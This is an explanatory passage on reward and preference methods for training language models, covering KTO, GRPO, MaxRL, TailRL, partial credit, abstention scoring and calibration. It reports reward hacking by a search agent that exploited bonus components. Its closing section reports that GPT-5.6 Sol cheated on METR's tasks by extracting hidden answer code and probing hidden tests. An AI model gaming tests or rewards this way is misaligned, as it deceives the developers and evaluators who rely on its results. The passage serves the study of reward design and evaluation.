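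Nash learning from human feedback drops the fixed benchmark and looks for a policy that does well against every alternative. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives an example, similar to Efron's dice, in which three policies pick numbers at random from {2, 4, 9}, {1, 6, 8} and {3, 5, 7}, and the higher number wins. Each policy loses to one of the others with probability 5/9, but an equal mixture of the three wins half the time against each. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of these methods, people's preferences can form such cycles when different qualities decide different comparisons. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies the approach to diffusion models, which are widely used to generate images.

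The same review reports that pairwise comparisons can't identify the types of labeller who produced them. For example, half of one group might rank three responses A ≻ B ≻ C and the other half C ≻ B ≻ A, while another group is split evenly between B ≻ A ≻ C and C ≻ A ≻ B. Both groups split evenly on every pair, even though B is nobody's favourite in the first group and A is nobody's favourite in the second. Asking each person to rank all three responses would distinguish the groups, and rankings are still ordinal feedback.

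### Good and bad responses

Labellers can also mark single responses as good or bad. These binary labels contain less detail than a ranking of many responses, but they apply one standard across prompts, which comparisons within a prompt do not. The table shows what a developer would learn about the medical and spelling corrections from each kind of feedback.

| Feedback | Medical correction | Spelling correction | Does it show which matters more? |
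|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Better | Better | No |
| Good/bad labels | From bad to good | From good to good | Yes, unless the labeller also marks the misspelt response as bad |
| Graded comparison | Much better | Slightly better | Yes, if the grades differ |
| Stated amount | 100 | 0.2 | Yes, and by how much |

*KTO* (2024), named after Kahneman and Tversky, introduced a widely used method for training on good/bad labels. It defines the reward for a response as r = ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] and compares r with a reference point z, the model's average reward on its own responses. A good response adds λ₁σ(β(r − z)) to the objective and a bad one adds λ₂σ(β(z − r)), where σ is the S-shaped Bradley-Terry curve, β controls its steepness, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. The developer can raise λ₁ if good examples are rare. *SLIME* (2026) reports that KTO can handle very unbalanced data and has matched or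 exceeded methods such as DPO. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) builds on KTO to train models that write code.

KTO's designers expected binary labels to be weaker than comparisons but hoped to make up for it with volume, because such labels are cheaper and more plentiful. KTO can do as well as DPO even on the same data, which they attribute to the flat ends of the S-shaped curve. If a response has a good label but β(r − z) is −4, the label has about a fourteenth of the influence it would have at zero. This helps if the label is a mistake, but KTO may also fail to learn from correct labels that are hard to fit. In that case, the designers suggest a lower β and longer training.

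They also argue that KTO copes better than DPO when labellers contradict one another. Suppose 60 per cent of labellers prefer A to B, but the original model gives B twice as often as A. With τ = 1, DPO multiplies the odds of A over B by 1.5, from 0.5 to 0.75. The trained model therefore still gives B more often, although A has the higher implied reward.

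## Training on pass/fail and graded scores

KTO relies on people to label responses good or bad. For some tasks a program, called a verifier, can do the labelling, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with the known one or running tests on code. Training on a verifier's labels is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In the simplest version, a correct output gets a reward of 1 and an incorrect one gets 0. The verifier is then a success predicate, and the model's expected reward is its probability of success, or pass rate.

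A common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model attempt each problem several times and subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. Training then makes above-average attempts more likely and below-average ones less likely. If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each pass counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. Many versions also divide these differences by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

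### The reward and the trained model

Rewards change the model's parameters during training. The finished model receives no rewards when it answers a question, and nothing in it has to correspond to the verifier. Training with a success predicate therefore doesn't necessarily produce an agent that, like Bostrom's paperclip maker, maximises its probability of success.

Suppose a developer trains a courier on streets where the customer's door is always red and every other door is white. A courier that looks for the customer and a courier that looks for a red door both get a reward of 1 on every run, so the rewards don't favor either one. In a town where the customer has a blue door, only the first will deliver. A graded reward has the same problem if both couriers get the same scores. The verifier can also cause this problem, because code that solves a task and code that merely passes the tests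 earn the same reward unless the tests catch every mistake.

Mathematical results about a reward show which policies score highest, but it takes experiments to show which policy training produces and how that policy behaves on new tasks.

### Many correct answers

A prompt can have many correct outputs, such as different proofs of one theorem. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that a model that always gives the same correct output gets the same expected reward as one that gives a variety of correct outputs. His example has five possible outputs, of which the first three are correct. The base model is the model before training.

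| Policy | Probabilities of outputs 1 to 5 | Expected reward | KL divergence from base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Base model restricted to correct outputs | 0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.69 |
| Output 1 only | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 2.30 |
| Varied, with some errors | 0.19, 0.41, 0.33, 0.03, 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.44 |
| Concentrated on output 3 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.88, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.98 | 1.22 |

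The second and third policies both have the highest possible reward. As in RLHF, the developer can separate them by subtracting τ times the KL divergence. The best policy then multiplies the base model's probability of every correct output by e^(1/τ) and rescales the total to 1, so the correct outputs keep their relative frequencies. With τ = 0.455, the factor is 9 and the correct outputs get probabilities of 0.18, 0.40 and 0.32. As τ shrinks, the probability of an error approaches zero and the best policy approaches the base model restricted to correct outputs, which is the closest to the base model of all the policies that are always correct.

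The pass rate a given τ produces depends on how often the base model is right. To get 90 per cent of outputs right, a developer needs τ = 0.23 if the base model is right 10 per cent of the time, and τ = 0.45 if it is right half the time. Dymetman therefore suggests choosing a target pass rate and calculating τ from it.

Training may also be unable to reach the restricted base model, because a language model generates text one piece at a time and can't represent every distribution over whole outputs. Suppose training can reach only the last two policies in the table. With τ = 0.1, the varied policy scores 0.93 − 0.1 × 0.44 = 0.886 and the concentrated one scores 0.858. With τ = 0.05, the scores are 0.908 and 0.919. Under the weaker penalty, the concentrated policy's extra 0.05 of expected reward is enough to give it the higher score, even though it has lost most of the variety.

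Dymetman demonstrates this with a small model that writes three digits, each 0, 1 or 2. The verifier passes a sequence if the first and last digits match, but the model chooses each digit based only on the one before it, so it has no access to the first digit when it writes the third. With τ = 0.2, training puts 97 per cent of the probability on 000, 111 and 222, which the model can produce by copying the previous digit. The restricted base model would give almost half its probability to the other six correct sequences. With τ = 0.1, training puts 97 per cent on 000 alone.

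The last stage of this collapse must come from the training procedure, since the objective doesn't favour it. A model that picks the first digit at random and copies it twice is also always correct, and it can stay closer to the base model than one that always writes 000, so it scores higher for any positive τ. Dymetman reports that a model with enough memory to represent the restricted base model also collapses when τ is small, for the same kind of reason.

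He stresses that the small model could have kept much more variety. But one of the two policies he offers as evidence is correct only 39 per cent of the time, hardly better than the base model's 35 per cent. A developer who needs a single correct answer would be better off with the collapsed model.

Dymetman cites Yue and colleagues (2025), Li and colleagues (2025) and Kruszewski and colleagues (2026) as evidence that large models lose variety. By his account, they found that RLVR makes a model more likely to succeed on one attempt but less likely to succeed at least once in many attempts, sometimes less likely than the base model. For example, suppose a base model has a 0.3 chance of solving each problem, and the trained model always solves 60 per cent of the problems and never solves the rest. The average success rate on one attempt rises from 0.3 to 0.6, but the average chance of at least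 one success in 16 attempts falls from over 0.99 to 0.6.

That finding is related to the collapse in Dymetman's examples but differs from it. A model that gives the same correct proof every time solves the problem however many attempts it gets. If success over many attempts falls, the model must have become less likely to find any correct answer to some problems, which is a more serious loss than giving up alternative proofs.

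### When every attempt gets the same score

If all the attempts in a group pass, or all fail, each reward equals the average and GRPO learns nothing from the problem. With a pass rate of p and N independent attempts, the probability of getting at least one pass and at least one failure is

1 − pᴺ − (1 − p)ᴺ.

With eight attempts, the chance of getting both passes and failures is 0.99 at a pass rate of 0.5, 0.57 at 0.1, and 0.08 at either 0.01 or 0.99, so very easy problems waste as many attempts as very hard ones. Mixed groups also differ in value, since four passes and four failures give 16 ways to compare a success with a failure, while one pass and seven failures give only seven.

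Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, try to keep pass rates near 0.5. When only one or two of eight attempts pass, their method replays the beginning of a successful attempt and lets the model continue. When six or seven pass, it replays the beginning of a failed attempt, which makes the problem harder. It adjusts the length of the replayed part as the model improves, and trains the model only on the steps after that part.

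On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, a 14-billion-parameter model trained with the method reached the baseline's best score in about half the time, and a 32-billion-parameter model did so about 1.5 times as fast. The smaller model's best score rose from 27.4 to 29.5 per cent, but this difference is less certain because the scores average eight evaluations of each model, not several training runs. In a mathematics experiment, the full method, which helps with hard problems and makes easy ones harder, reached its best training score 1.92 times as fast as the baseline. It was only 1.13 times as fast when it left easy problems alone, so making them harder accounted for much of the gain.

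The method needs at least one success to replay. It does nothing for a problem on which all eight attempts fail.

### Maximising the logarithm of success

Raising one problem's pass rate from 0.50 to 0.51 adds as much to the average pass rate as raising another's from 0.01 to 0.02. MaxRL, which Tajwar and colleagues introduced in 2026, instead maximises the average logarithm of the pass rate. The first improvement then raises that problem's logarithm by 0.02 and the second by 0.69, so the improvement on the harder problem counts about 35 times as much.

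Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, explain how this relates to repeated attempts. For a pass rate q, the logarithm is

ln q = −[(1 − q) + (1 − q)²/2 + (1 − q)³/3 + …],

and (1 − q)ᵏ is the probability that k attempts all fail. Maximising ln q therefore reduces the chance of total failure for every number of attempts at once, with less weight on larger numbers.

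On a single problem, the logarithm rises whenever the pass rate does, so both objectives have the same best policy. Across several problems, they can have different best policies if raising the pass rate on one problem lowers it on another. Suppose model A has pass rates of 0.9 and 0.1 on two problems, while model B has 0.4 on both. A has the higher average pass rate, 0.5 against 0.4, but B has the higher average logarithm. If users get one attempt per problem, A solves more problems on average. With eight attempts, B solves 98 per cent of problems on average and A solves 78 per cent. A developer who switches to the logarithm is no longer maximising the probability of success on one attempt, even though the verifier hasn't changed.

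The logarithm also can't add information that the attempts don't contain. In theory, a problem with a pass rate of 0.01 gets a weight of 100. With only eight attempts per group, Ramasubramanian and colleagues' formula gives it an effective weight of (1 − 0.99⁸)/0.01, or about 7.7, because most groups contain no success to reinforce.

TailRL extends the idea to graded rewards between 0 and 1. Like Russo's random labels, it treats each possible threshold as a separate pass/fail test, but it maximises the average logarithm of the probability of passing. In practice, it divides the credit for each threshold equally among the attempts that exceed it. If four attempts score 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 1, each of the first three gets 0.2/4 = 0.05. The last gets 0.05 plus all the credit for the thresholds above 0.2, which is 0.8. It therefore has 17 times the weight of each of the others, although its score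 is only five times theirs.

Ramasubramanian and colleagues report that, when the task was to make programs run faster, GRPO and a similar method, which both maximise average reward, collapsed into copying the original program. TailRL achieved a 7.7-fold speed-up, measured on the best of 1,024 attempts. That measure suits a method designed to produce occasional excellent results, but a developer who will run only one attempt may care more about the average. TailRL still needs a cardinal score, not just a ranking of programs, because stretching the upper part of the scale gives the thresholds there more weight.

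### Partial credit

A graded score can help when every attempt fails, if some come closer than others. But it also rewards wrong outputs, and training may settle on those.

Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask*, compared the two kinds of score by training a three-billion-parameter model to use a search engine and a calculator. The binary score was 1 if the answer exactly matched the reference and 0 otherwise. The graded score was token-level F1, which measures how much the words of the two answers overlap. If the reference is "12 March 1985", for example, the answer "14 March 1985" scores about 0.67. The researchers evaluated both trained models by exact match.

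Averaged over five sets of questions, the model trained with graded rewards scored 48.2 and the one trained with binary rewards scored 48.0. Graded rewards did better on factual questions, raising the score from 21.1 to 22.9 on the hardest set, but worse on arithmetic and financial questions, where one wrong digit or a missing minus sign makes an answer wrong even if the rest matches the reference. If the correct answer is "minus 12.5 per cent", for example, "12.5 per cent" would score 0.86 when each word and number counts as one unit. Whether partial credit helps depends on whether a nearly right answer is a step towards the right one.

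The same experiments show that a binary result can provide graded information about individual steps. A critic, a second part of the system, learns to predict the probability of success after each step, and each step gets credit for the change in that prediction. Suppose a search raises the predicted probability from 0.4 to 0.7, the model then misreads the result, which lowers it to 0.2, and the final answer is wrong. The search gets +0.3, the misreading −0.5 and the answer −0.2. The intermediate predictions cancel, as potentials do, so the total is −0.4, which is the final reward of 0 minus the initial prediction. When Kumar and colleagues merged the credit for searching with the credit for reading the result, the average fell from 48.0 to 46.0, a much larger change than the one from grading the final answer.

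Verma's *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) recommends partial credit when the reward is stuck at zero. The book also describes failures, including a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. After a search agent exploited a reward with several components, Verma made the reward depend on correctness. These results come from one practitioner's small training runs, but simple arithmetic shows how such a failure can arise.

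Suppose a search agent gets 1 for a correct answer, 0.3 for running a search and 0.2 for using the right format. It can choose a careful method that answers correctly 40 per cent of the time but gets neither bonus, or a routine that always gets both bonuses and is correct 5 per cent of the time. The careful method scores 0.40 on average and the routine scores 0.55. If the developer gives the bonuses only for correct answers, the routine's average falls to 0.05 × 1.5 = 0.075 and the careful method scores higher. But an agent that never answers correctly then gets no reward at all, which is the problem partial credit was meant to solve. One way to deal with this is to start with partial credit and add the correctness condition once the agent exploits it, as Verma does.

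### Guessing and abstaining

A model that doesn't know an answer can guess or abstain by saying "I don't know". Under the usual pass/fail scoring, abstaining and answering wrongly both score 0. A guess with a 30 per cent chance of being right has an expected score of 0.3, so guessing is better. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that abstaining is never optimal under such scoring, whatever the model believes about the answer.

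In "Why Language Models Hallucinate", Kalai and his coauthors checked ten popular tests of language models and found that nine used binary scoring with no credit for abstaining. The tenth used a graded rubric, which they think may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains invented facts. They also asked a model for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

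Moving "I don't know" to the other side of the line doesn't help. If it counts as a success, the model can get a perfect score by never answering. The developer needs at least three levels, and has to decide how far apart they should be. Kalai and colleagues propose giving 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for an error, where t is the confidence above which the model should answer. An answer with probability c of being right has an expected score of

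c − (1 − c)t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when c is greater than t.

| Penalty for an error | Answer if confidence is above | Expected score at 30% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −6.0 | −1.0 |

The paper gives the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.

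A developer can get the same behaviour by rewarding abstention instead of penalising errors. For example, scores of 1, 0.75 and 0 for correct answers, abstentions and errors are a positive affine transformation of 1, 0 and −3. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tests rewards for abstaining in RLVR and reports that moderate rewards can significantly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

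The right threshold depends on the use, since a wrong dose in a medical answer is worse than a wrong date in a quiz. Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to match the penalty to the harm each time. They suggest stating the threshold in the question, so that one model can guess when the penalty is low and abstain when it is high. This assumes that the model can judge its own confidence and act on it. Changing a test also doesn't directly change a model. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research, says that evaluations don't themselves cause hallucinations, but that most of them measure performance in a way that encourages guessing.

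### Rewarding calibrated confidence

A model could also answer every question and state how confident it is, leaving the user to decide whether to rely on it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train models to do this by subtracting a penalty called the Brier score from the usual reward. If the model states a confidence of q, its reward is

1 − (1 − q)² for a correct answer, and −q² for a wrong one.

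If an answer has a 0.3 chance of being right, claiming certainty gives an expected reward of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, while stating a confidence of 0.3 gives 0.09, the highest possible for that answer. In general, when an answer has probability p of being right, stating p as the confidence gives an expected reward of p². Since p² increases with p, the model also does best to choose the answer most likely to be correct.

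Not every penalty that encourages honest confidence has this second property. With the logarithmic score, the expected reward for honest confidence is p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model's answer is right. For p = 0.3, this is −0.31, so the model would get a higher reward, 0, by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero. The same is true whenever its best answer has less than about a 65 per cent chance of being right.

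Damani and colleagues trained a model with seven billion parameters on questions that require facts from several documents. They measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right.

| Model | Accuracy on trained task | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other tasks | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
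| Binary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Binary reward with Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The combined reward lowered accuracy on the trained task by less than one percentage point and almost eliminated the calibration error there. On other tasks, the error fell to 0.21, about half its value before training but still substantial.

The model trained with the binary reward was right 63 per cent of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37, which is what one would expect if it nearly always claimed to be certain. Its training had never rewarded or penalised statements of confidence, which the researchers asked for only during testing. The binary reward therefore did not specify how confident the model should say it was, and its stated confidence became less well calibrated on unfamiliar tasks. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the same combination of correctness and Brier score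 to train models that reason before answering.

The combined reward also changes how much improvement on each problem counts. Because its value is p², raising a pass rate from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17, while raising one from 0.1 to 0.2 adds only 0.03. If a model has to trade improvement on one problem for improvement on another, this reward favours the problems the model already does well on, which is the opposite of the logarithm's effect.

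The model also learns to predict whether the verifier will accept an answer, and the verifier may be wrong. In these experiments, the verifier required an exact match with the reference answer. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) warns that such a check can reject a valid answer because its form is missing from the accepted list. A model that recognised these cases would get a higher reward by stating low confidence in an answer it had every reason to believe.

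### What counts as a solved task

A verifier's definition of success can matter more than whether its scores are binary or graded. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found this in June 2026 when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate the model's 50 per cent time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) describes this horizon as the time a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

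GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on METR's tasks. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it submitted intermediate work containing code designed to reveal the hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. The model's estimated time horizon depends heavily on how METR scores the attempts that involved cheating.

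| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

All three estimates come from the same attempts. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it doesn't consider any of the estimates robust. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, and 270 hours is far beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably. METR concluded from other test results and the general trend that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art.

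If a developer used tests like these as a verifier in training and didn't detect the cheating, an exploit would earn the same reward as a solution. Training would then make exploits more likely wherever they worked more often than honest attempts. METR's post doesn't establish that this is why GPT-5.6 Sol cheats, and METR notes that the wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats.

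Counting cheating as failure makes sense for someone who wants working software, but the resulting estimate of the model's capability can be too high or too low. It can be too high because exploits that METR missed still count as successes, and too low because a model caught cheating gets a failure even if it could have solved the task honestly.
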